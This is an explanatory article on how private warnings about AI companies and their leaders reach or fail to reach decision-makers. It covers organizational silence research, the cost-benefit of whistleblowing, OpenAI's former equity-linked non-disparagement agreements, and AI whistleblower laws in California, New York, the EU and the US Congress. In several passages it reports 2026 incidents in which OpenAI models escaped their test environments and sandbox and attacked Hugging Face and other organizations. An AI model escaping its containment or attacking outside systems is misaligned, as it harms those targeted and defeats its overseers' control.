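# How private warnings about AI companies and their leaders reach, or fail to reach, the people who could act

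## How a private warning travels and who could act on it

A private warning is negative information about an organization or its leaders that someone passes on without making it public. In 2026 two employees of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later the models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organizations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

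The people who first see trouble at an AI company are usually engineers and researchers, few of whom can stop a test, postpone a release or replace a chief executive. Decision-makers are the people with the power to act on a warning, such as directors, executives, funders, investors and regulators. Outsiders mostly learn about private warnings from cases that ended badly, because warnings that executives quietly heeded or that proved mistaken seldom make the news. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes concerns that staff raised before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but it appeared only after OpenAI had disclosed a recording device in an executive conference room.

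### Five steps and their losses

Before a warning can change anything, someone must notice a problem, decide to speak, and reach a person with power. That person must then believe the warning and act on it.

Any of the five steps can fail. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The two employees who sent the emails had noticed the danger, spoken up and reached the right people. It is harder to tell what went wrong after that. An executive who answered with release dates could have doubted the danger, or could have accepted it and thought the schedule mattered more. More evidence might persuade an executive who doubted the danger, but it would do little to sway one who had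 already weighed it against the schedule.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how the losses add up. Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The share of warnings that lead to action is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Of 100 problems, people notice 80 and speak about 64. Some 51 warnings reach a decision-maker, who believes 41 and acts on 33. The 80% is an invented figure, and real rates surely vary a great deal. Still, the arithmetic has a practical use. Making one of the five steps perfect raises the result only to 41%, and for half of all warnings to get through, every step would have to succeed about 87% of the time. One very weak step does more damage than several mediocre ones: if only a fifth of those who notice a problem speak up, and the other steps stay at 80%, the result falls to 8%. A new hotline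 will therefore achieve little at a company whose executives ignore the calls.

The calculation covers only sound warnings. Some warnings are wrong, and a decision-maker who checks a false accusation and rejects it has done their job.

Real steps are also not independent, because companies differ. A company where people feel safe speaking is probably also one where managers listen. Suppose half of all companies succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average per step is still 80%, but the first group acts on 77% of warnings and the second on 12%, so "one in three" describes neither group.

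Several warnings may also depend on the same person. If three employees each notice a problem and each warning's chance of getting action is independent of the others, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets action. If all three have to go through one executive, who will accept the warning from either all of them or none of them, the chance drops to 57%. Adding more employees cannot raise it above 64%, the chance that this executive believes the warning and acts on it. These figures are a reason to have more than one route to a decision-maker.

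### Why people keep quiet

People guess how a warning will end before they decide whether to give it, and this is the most important link between the steps. In *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of their 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken put this guess at the center of their theory of "organizational silence", where most employees know about a problem but hardly anyone tells those at the top. They argue that employees stay silent because they expect to be punished and expect that speaking up would make no difference.

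Morrison and Milliken, management scholars at New York University, trace these expectations to managers. Managers dislike negative feedback, and they find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers who think this way set up few channels for bad news, show irritation when it arrives, and ask for the opinions of people likely to share theirs. If an employee objects and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues tell each other that the objection was the cause, whether or not it was. A warning that fails at the fifth step therefore makes the second step less likely the next time, and top managers may take the resulting silence for consent.

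Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, made a similar argument about their own case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. If last month's normal conduct was now a ground for dismissal, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. In a statement that the Associated Press quoted that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". If Morrison and Milliken are right, the effect on the remaining staff depends less on the company's actual reasons than on what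 those staff believe the reasons were.

It is uncertain how common silence is. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The same percentage appears in a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, that study was based on interviews with 40 full-time employees, so 85% would be 34 people. The figure also counts someone who held back once the same as someone who holds back every week, so it doesn't measure how often the second step succeeds.

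People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no boss to fear. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in 1970 with an experiment presented to participants as a study of consumer preferences. According to the blog *Behaviour Change* (2014), one group overheard that a man named Glen Lester should call home at once because there was very bad news for him, while the other group overheard that the news was good. When Lester arrived, the experimenters observed how much of the message participants gave him and whether they offered it unprompted. Those who had heard the bad news were more reluctant to pass it on. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser ruled out the obvious explanations by designing the experiment so that participants had no history with Lester, had not caused the news, and could expect neither reward nor punishment for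 delivering it. They named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

Later work found the effect in other settings. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a field study at an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about a grant. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (O'Neal, Levine and Frank, 1979) describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if lost, and counted how many the finders sent on. Finders sent on fewer cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had never met the addressee, so face-to-face embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation.

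Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Most earlier studies suggested that messengers fear the recipient will think badly of them. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score and that the friend wanted to know it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did, and it made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text message or by email. But an imagined talk with a friend is very different from a report to an executive, where the fear of blame has some basis. The Psychologist reported on 11 experiments in which Leslie John and colleagues at Harvard found that people thought badly of messengers who had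 no control over the bad news they brought. An employee with a warning is in a worse position than those messengers, because the warning often implies that the recipient made a mistake.

Someone who does not want to speak can also leave. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) called these two responses to a declining organization "voice", trying to change it from within, and "exit", quitting it or buying elsewhere. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that keeps dissatisfied members from leaving at once, which gives voice more time to work. Management may take a complaint more seriously if the person complaining could leave, because it may want to keep them. When exit is very easy, however, those who care most about quality go first, and the organization loses the people most likely to object. Hirschman observed this on the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding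 customers switched to trucks while public money covered the losses.

The theory fits AI companies well. A safety researcher with offers from competitors can leave quickly, but the board learns very little from a resignation without an explanation. Hirschman described how doubters inside the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War became official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore discount. A researcher who stays and objects to every release may lose credibility in the same way.

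### Who can act, and how

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Stop a test, delay a release, pause training, move staff and money to safety work | They often made the decision that the warning criticizes |
| The board and its safety committee | Question executives, order an investigation, hold back a release, replace the chief executive | They depend on management for most of their information |
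| Investors and philanthropic funders | Refuse money, attach conditions to it, ask for a seat on the board | They have much less leverage once they have paid |
| Third-party evaluators | Test models, examine incidents, publish findings | They cannot order changes, and they need the company's consent for access |
| Regulators and other government bodies | Demand documents and testimony, bring cases, press for a slower release | They need a legal basis for compulsion, and few of them see inside the company |

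Executives can act fastest. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (a closed-off test environment), OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and shifted resources towards safety. Its executives could therefore have done this earlier, though it would have hurt the business. An employee who wants to warn executives has to know which of them decides, and job titles may not show this. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, OpenAI staff said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved.

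Some bodies above or alongside the executives are supposed to check them. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, whereas an advisory group can only recommend. An employee's warning may therefore reach a body with "safety" in its name without reaching anyone who can delay a release.

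Investors and funders have the most influence before they sign, when a warning about a founder can end a negotiation in a day. If the warning arrives a year later, they would lose money by acting on it, so they have a reason to doubt it.

A third-party evaluator is an outside organization that tests a company's models or examines its incidents. One evaluator, METR, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on the same day that OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Evaluators can confirm or refute a technical claim that a director would otherwise have to take on trust. This helps with the fourth step, but they have no authority over the fifth. They can also easily lose access. On September 12, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep that promise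 and said they feared the company would use their own dismissal as a reason to cut back.

Governments can compel companies to act, but they also get results by asking. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The press has none of these powers, but it can tell all the decision-makers at once by making the warning public.

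### Hazards and character

How a private warning travels and who could act on it depend largely on what the warning is about. A hazard warning is about a danger in a product or practice, such as a test without proper monitoring. A character warning is about a leader's honesty or conduct. It might claim, for example, that a chief executive misleads the board.

Hazards usually leave records, so a second engineer can check the logs to see whether the monitoring covered a given test, and the two sides can argue about the risk without accusing each other of lying. Hazard warnings also tend to have an official recipient. According to 杨, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company has dedicated channels for safety concerns and takes every report seriously.

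Evidence about a leader's character is typically scattered across small incidents, such as a broken promise or two colleagues hearing different versions of the same story, and each may have an innocent explanation. Different people know about different incidents, so none of them sees a pattern, and the first to speak has the weakest case. The human resources and legal departments are the obvious places to report a concern, but they normally answer to the chief executive. The board is the remaining option, but it often hears about staff through the chief executive too. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it cited a lack of candor rather than any particular hazard. He was back within five days, and a law firm's later review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

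Because character warnings have no official recipient, people tend to share them with colleagues they trust. These colleagues form a whisper network, a group whose members warn one another in confidence about a person or organization. People generally share bad news more readily with uninvolved third parties than with the person it concerns. This is a serious problem for the accused, who cannot answer an allegation they have never heard. Decision-makers have good reason to ask for stronger evidence for a character warning than for a hazard warning, because a mistaken character warning can end a person's career, while a mistaken hazard warning may waste some days of engineering work. However, insiders find evidence for character warnings harder to produce.

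One type of warning can also lead to the other. If an engineer reports a hazard to an executive who does nothing, the engineer now has a complaint about the executive as well, and needs a different recipient with authority over that executive. The emails of 2026, for example, were about monitoring, but by September the public argument was about whether OpenAI's leadership had ignored its own staff.

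## What it costs to speak: contracts, retaliation and legal protection

An employee who is deciding whether to give a warning compares the good it may do with what it may cost. The good is the chance that the report changes anything, times the value of the change. The cost is the chance of punishment, times the size of the loss. On this simple view, speaking makes sense when

p × V > q × C,

where p is the chance that the report brings a change that would not have come anyway, V is the value of that change, q is the chance of punishment and C is the loss if punishment comes.

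Most insiders can only guess at these numbers, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had a fairly good idea of C. When he left in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it. He refused, and so risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives the sum as 85% of his family's net worth. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was unsure how to value the equity.

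Together the two figures imply a net worth of about $2.35 million, of which about $350,000 would have remained. Kokotajlo believed he was forfeiting the money, so q was close to 1 and the right-hand side was about $2 million. Any change his refusal might bring about therefore had to be worth more than $6 million if the chance of it was one in three, or more than $200 million if the chance was 1%.

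Those sums are small beside the harms that worry safety researchers. One of the thresholds for a catastrophe in California's AI safety law is $1 billion of damage. A $2 million sacrifice would be worthwhile if it had more than a one in 500 chance of averting that much damage. But the insider would bear the whole loss and receive little of the benefit. Spread evenly over the US population, $1 billion comes to about $3 each, so a purely self-interested insider would never make the sacrifice. Speaking up therefore depends on people who care a good deal about strangers, unless a law or company policy lowers q and C or offers a reward.

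A comparison in dollars also understates the sacrifice when a family loses most of what it owns. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, a family with $2.35 million would accept an even chance of losing $2 million only if the other outcome was a gain of more than $13 million.

### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

OpenAI's staff expected to receive most of their pay as equity, which vested on a schedule, and they tended to regard the vested part as already theirs. On May 17, 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize it for the rest of their lives (Simon Willison reproduces the passage on his blog). Piper reported that anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, and that even acknowledging the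 agreement existed was a breach.

An ordinary severance deal offers extra money for silence, and an employee who turns it down is no worse off than before. Under OpenAI's agreement, employees who refused stood to lose money they had already earned, and the company paid nothing extra to those who signed. The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to challenge. Departing employees could not learn from their predecessors what they were about to sign, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them. Several well-known staff had just resigned, and *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as writing that people were left to speculate about the reasons because no one who had worked at OpenAI was talking.

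Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that he said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of it. He also wrote that it should never have been in any document and that he was embarrassed. Five days after its first article, Vox reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that included the power to cancel equity, though a signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the clause. Vox also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged, which were the usual way to turn equity in a private company into cash. OpenAI said it was sorry that it had not changed the language sooner.

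The company told former employees in writing that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo therefore never lost the $2 million, but he had to decide before he knew he would keep it. He also remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, which covers the company's secrets but not opinions about it.

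A promise not to enforce a clause does not fully remove the fear the clause created. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had signed to keep the right to sell his equity, told TIME in June 2024 that by giving an interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. The second number counts only public statements, so it may reflect how few people discuss their contracts more than how many OpenAI released.

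### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo helped organize "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published on June 4, 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, about half of them withheld their names, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and much of what they feared was legal.

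They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

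OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and was proud of its safety record. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME.

Some readers found the letter thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The newsletter's explanation was that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Confidentiality can thus make it riskier to give details, and a warning without details is less likely to convince anyone.

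Companies have done the most to meet the first demand. OpenAI dropped the threat to equity before the letter appeared. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity but had included them in some severance agreements. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. By the summer of 2025 it was the only leading AI company to have published such a policy in full, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades the companies on safety. California has since required the largest developers to have an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The fourth demand went furthest beyond existing practice, and California's legislators did not adopt it.

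### What confidentiality protects

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the best internal argument against the letter. TIME quotes him as writing that safety work needs "a basic foundation of trust" that colleagues will keep confidences, and that the letter was "a massive crack in that foundation". His point applies even to a company with no wrongdoing to hide. A team that studies how a model could help someone build a weapon has to write down what it finds. If any member might publish the notes, the others will write less or exclude that member.

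Companies also have secrets that outsiders could misuse. Someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Attackers can exploit an unrepaired security flaw as soon as it is public. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor can copy a disclosed one for almost nothing. Nobody can take back a disclosure that turns out to be a mistake. Legislators accept these reasons too. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the state's AI law, lets companies black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

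These arguments support keeping particular information secret. They do little to justify a non-disparagement clause, which also forbids sharing opinions and facts that are already public. They are also weaker as objections to telling a regulator than to telling a newspaper, because officials can examine a secret without publishing it. TIME observed that Achiam's argument partly depends on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly. An employee who doubts that they do has less reason to keep the problem among colleagues, though the doubt may be mistaken.

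### Retaliation and who exposes fraud

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of AI-related whistleblowing and published accounts of 22, six about named people and 16 about anonymous ones. All six named people tried internal channels first. Three of them have since founded organizations, and one still works for the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed.

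AIWI also found that every named case led to some change at the company. That is weak evidence that speaking up works, because people rarely hear of a warning that changed nothing. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

The 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists in about a year. Anonymity lowers the chance of punishment but does not remove it. AIWI cites a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify employees who had seen information that later appeared in the press.

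Retaliation is hard to count because the two sides usually disagree about why someone lost a job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right, and the same problem arises in the dispute over the three researchers dismissed that October.

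Better numbers are available for finance. In "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", published in 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets, reasoning that a serious fraud at such a company nearly always leads to one. They removed suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 cases, and searched the record of each to find who first exposed the fraud.

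Employees accounted for 17% of cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), the agency that polices US financial markets. The media and regulators from outside finance each accounted for 13%. Of the employees the paper could identify by name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared such treatment.

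Financial rewards appeared to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who exposes a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These suits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, against 14% in industries where these suits were not available. Health care may differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, but it fits well with the idea that employees weigh the costs and benefits of speaking up.

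The 2010 sample contains only frauds that somebody caught. "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many went undetected. After the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined their books with unusual care. By comparing how much fraud then emerged at those companies and at others, the economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The 17% that employees exposed is therefore a share of detected frauds only, and some of the undetected ones presumably had witnesses who kept quiet.

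Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. Options tie an employee's wealth to the share price, which a scandal would lower, so they can discourage reporting even when a contract has no clause restricting criticism. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when unemployment benefits rose. Higher benefits reduced the income a worker would lose if fired, though they did nothing to make employers listen.

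### The law in December 2026

The US has no general statute protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Each whistleblower law covers certain people who tell certain recipients about certain subjects, and a report that does not meet all three conditions usually has no protection under that law.

| Law | Who | Subjects | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees for breaches of law only | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, legal fees; fine of up to $10,000 |
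| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Anyone may report, but without protection from retaliation | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | None for the person reporting |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, explicitly covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, on conditions, the public | Reinstatement and back pay; the employer must prove that its action had another cause |
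| SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can fine whoever obstructs the report; a related statute allows suits over retaliation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former AI employees; also contractors in a version of June 2026 | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of law | Federal government, including Congress; superiors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

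California's SB 53 was the first state law to bar companies that train the most powerful models from retaliating against people who make protected reports or signing contracts that prevent such reports. The protection depends heavily on the definition of a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

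*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, criticizes this threshold as high and hard to calculate. An engineer would not meet it by expecting 49 deaths, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or an attack of any size that a person had ordered the model to carry out. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, which eases the problem, but many will not know whether their estimate is reasonable until a court decides.

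The act's rules on proof are stronger. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues and must consider whether it would frighten other employees. These rules would help in disputes like the one in January 2026 if the subject qualified, but child-safety concerns about a product probably would not count as a catastrophic risk.

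The state's $10,000 fine is too small to deter large developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the act's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law also lacks a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies.

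Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share each quarter's reports with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The duty to share gives hazard warnings a route to the board that does not depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But as LawAI points out, few people may be entitled to use the channel, so the company could often guess who wrote a report, and the act does not forbid it to try. LawAI also doubts that a report to the state would achieve much. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law, and the emergency office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to order them to change anything.

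New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. The act as first proposed banned retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that it has no whistleblower protections. Members of the public will be able to report an incident, but the new office has to review only the reports that companies file. New York employees still have the state's general labor law. LawAI considers it broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of dangers to public health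 that break no law, including a significant danger to one person.

The European Union's protection is the widest. A single sentence in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act, as DATUREX's *Art. 87 AI Act* shows. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that protection against retaliation did not automatically apply to reports of these breaches until August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

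Under the directive, as Koivula and Koch describe it, a person can report through the company's channel, to a public authority, or both at once. They can go to the press if neither has dealt properly with the problem, generally within three months, or immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, which matters when both partners in a couple work in AI. A whistleblower may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. The directive does not cover national security matters.

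The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider may use it, but legal protection requires an employment relationship under EU law. A researcher with a Californian contract can therefore send a report but is not protected by the directive. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. Many of the dangers that employees notice before anyone else arise in such models.

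In US federal law, the most developed protection concerns investors. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and listed companies. In January 2024, a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from approaching the SEC. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee who reports to the SEC and suffers retaliation for it can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Koivula and Koch credit the program with enabling more than $6.3 billion in penalties since it began.

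The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements made employees give up their right to a reward and get permission before telling federal authorities anything. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. A safety problem qualifies only if someone connects it with investors, for example by showing that the company misled them about it.

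The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove the need for that connection. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, presents the bill as an answer to severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage reports to the federal government. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that a danger is "substantial and specific", with no minimum number of deaths. Federal employees have had that standard for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues, who write as advocates because their co-author Koch founded AIWI, call it the strongest proposal but still see gaps in it.

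Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups later urged the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, lists no step after it was introduced and referred to the responsible committee on the same day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment had not been adopted as of August.

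Congress could also override state AI laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would do so, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer federal bills on advanced AI that would not override stronger state laws, though all three were still proposals in December.

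### Three people under these laws

If an employee on a safety team in San Francisco believes that a model could escape and cause a catastrophe, SB 53 protects a report to a manager or the Attorney General. The protection does not clearly apply if the employee goes to a journalist or a third-party evaluator. It may also not cover a colleague who maintains the computers that train the model. LawAI calls it an open question whose job counts as managing the risk, and says a court may end up deciding. Warnings about smaller dangers may also go unprotected. OpenAI's models broke out and attacked other organizations in 2026, but to be protected, someone who had warned the Attorney General beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Under the proposed federal act, a substantial and specific danger would have been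 enough.

AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and find weaknesses, so these contractors may know more about a hazard than most employees. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but an analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal among the changes to the bill. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period could argue in court that they are an employee. Contractors who test models would be protected by New York's general law, and by the EU directive if EU law governs the work and the report concerns a breach. In Congress, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act was on the House's floor list on November 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America. But that bill is for people who work on government contracts, and most testing for AI companies is private work.

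An employee who privately tells a funder that the chief executive lies has the least protection. Dishonesty toward colleagues or directors is not in itself a catastrophic risk, and it often breaks no law. These laws also don't cover warnings to a funder, except through the EU's conditional right to go public, which is a poor fit for a confidential conversation. The employee might gain protection by reporting certain lies to the government instead. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report one to the Attorney General. If a lie deceived investors, the employee can report it to the SEC. But a chief executive who tells two directors different stories may have done neither. An employee who warns a funder about that could be fired with no claim under any of these whistleblower laws, and could also be sued for defamation.

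## Whisper networks and how much weight hearsay deserves

Employees without legal whistleblower protection can still warn colleagues in private, and most whisper networks begin this way. Someone has a bad experience with a boss and tells a friend who is considering working for the same person, and the friend tells someone else. Nobody runs the network, keeps a list of its members or withdraws outdated warnings.

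Warnings within one workplace usually travel by word of mouth, while networks that span an industry may use digital tools, according to AfterMeToo, a website about sexual harassment at work. Women working in and around the British parliament warned one another in a group chat, and women in US journalism used a shared spreadsheet. Sex workers have circulated reports of dangerous clients for decades, at first on paper.

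People pass such warnings only to those they trust because a careless listener could expose the person who spoke. The philosopher Karen Adkins, in *Gossip is a moral good*, notes that whispering also leaves no record, which lowers the risk of punishment. She considers whisper networks imperfect and sometimes exclusionary, but necessary where formal systems favor the powerful. However, without a record, people who hear the warning later have nothing to check it against.

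### What a warning loses on the way

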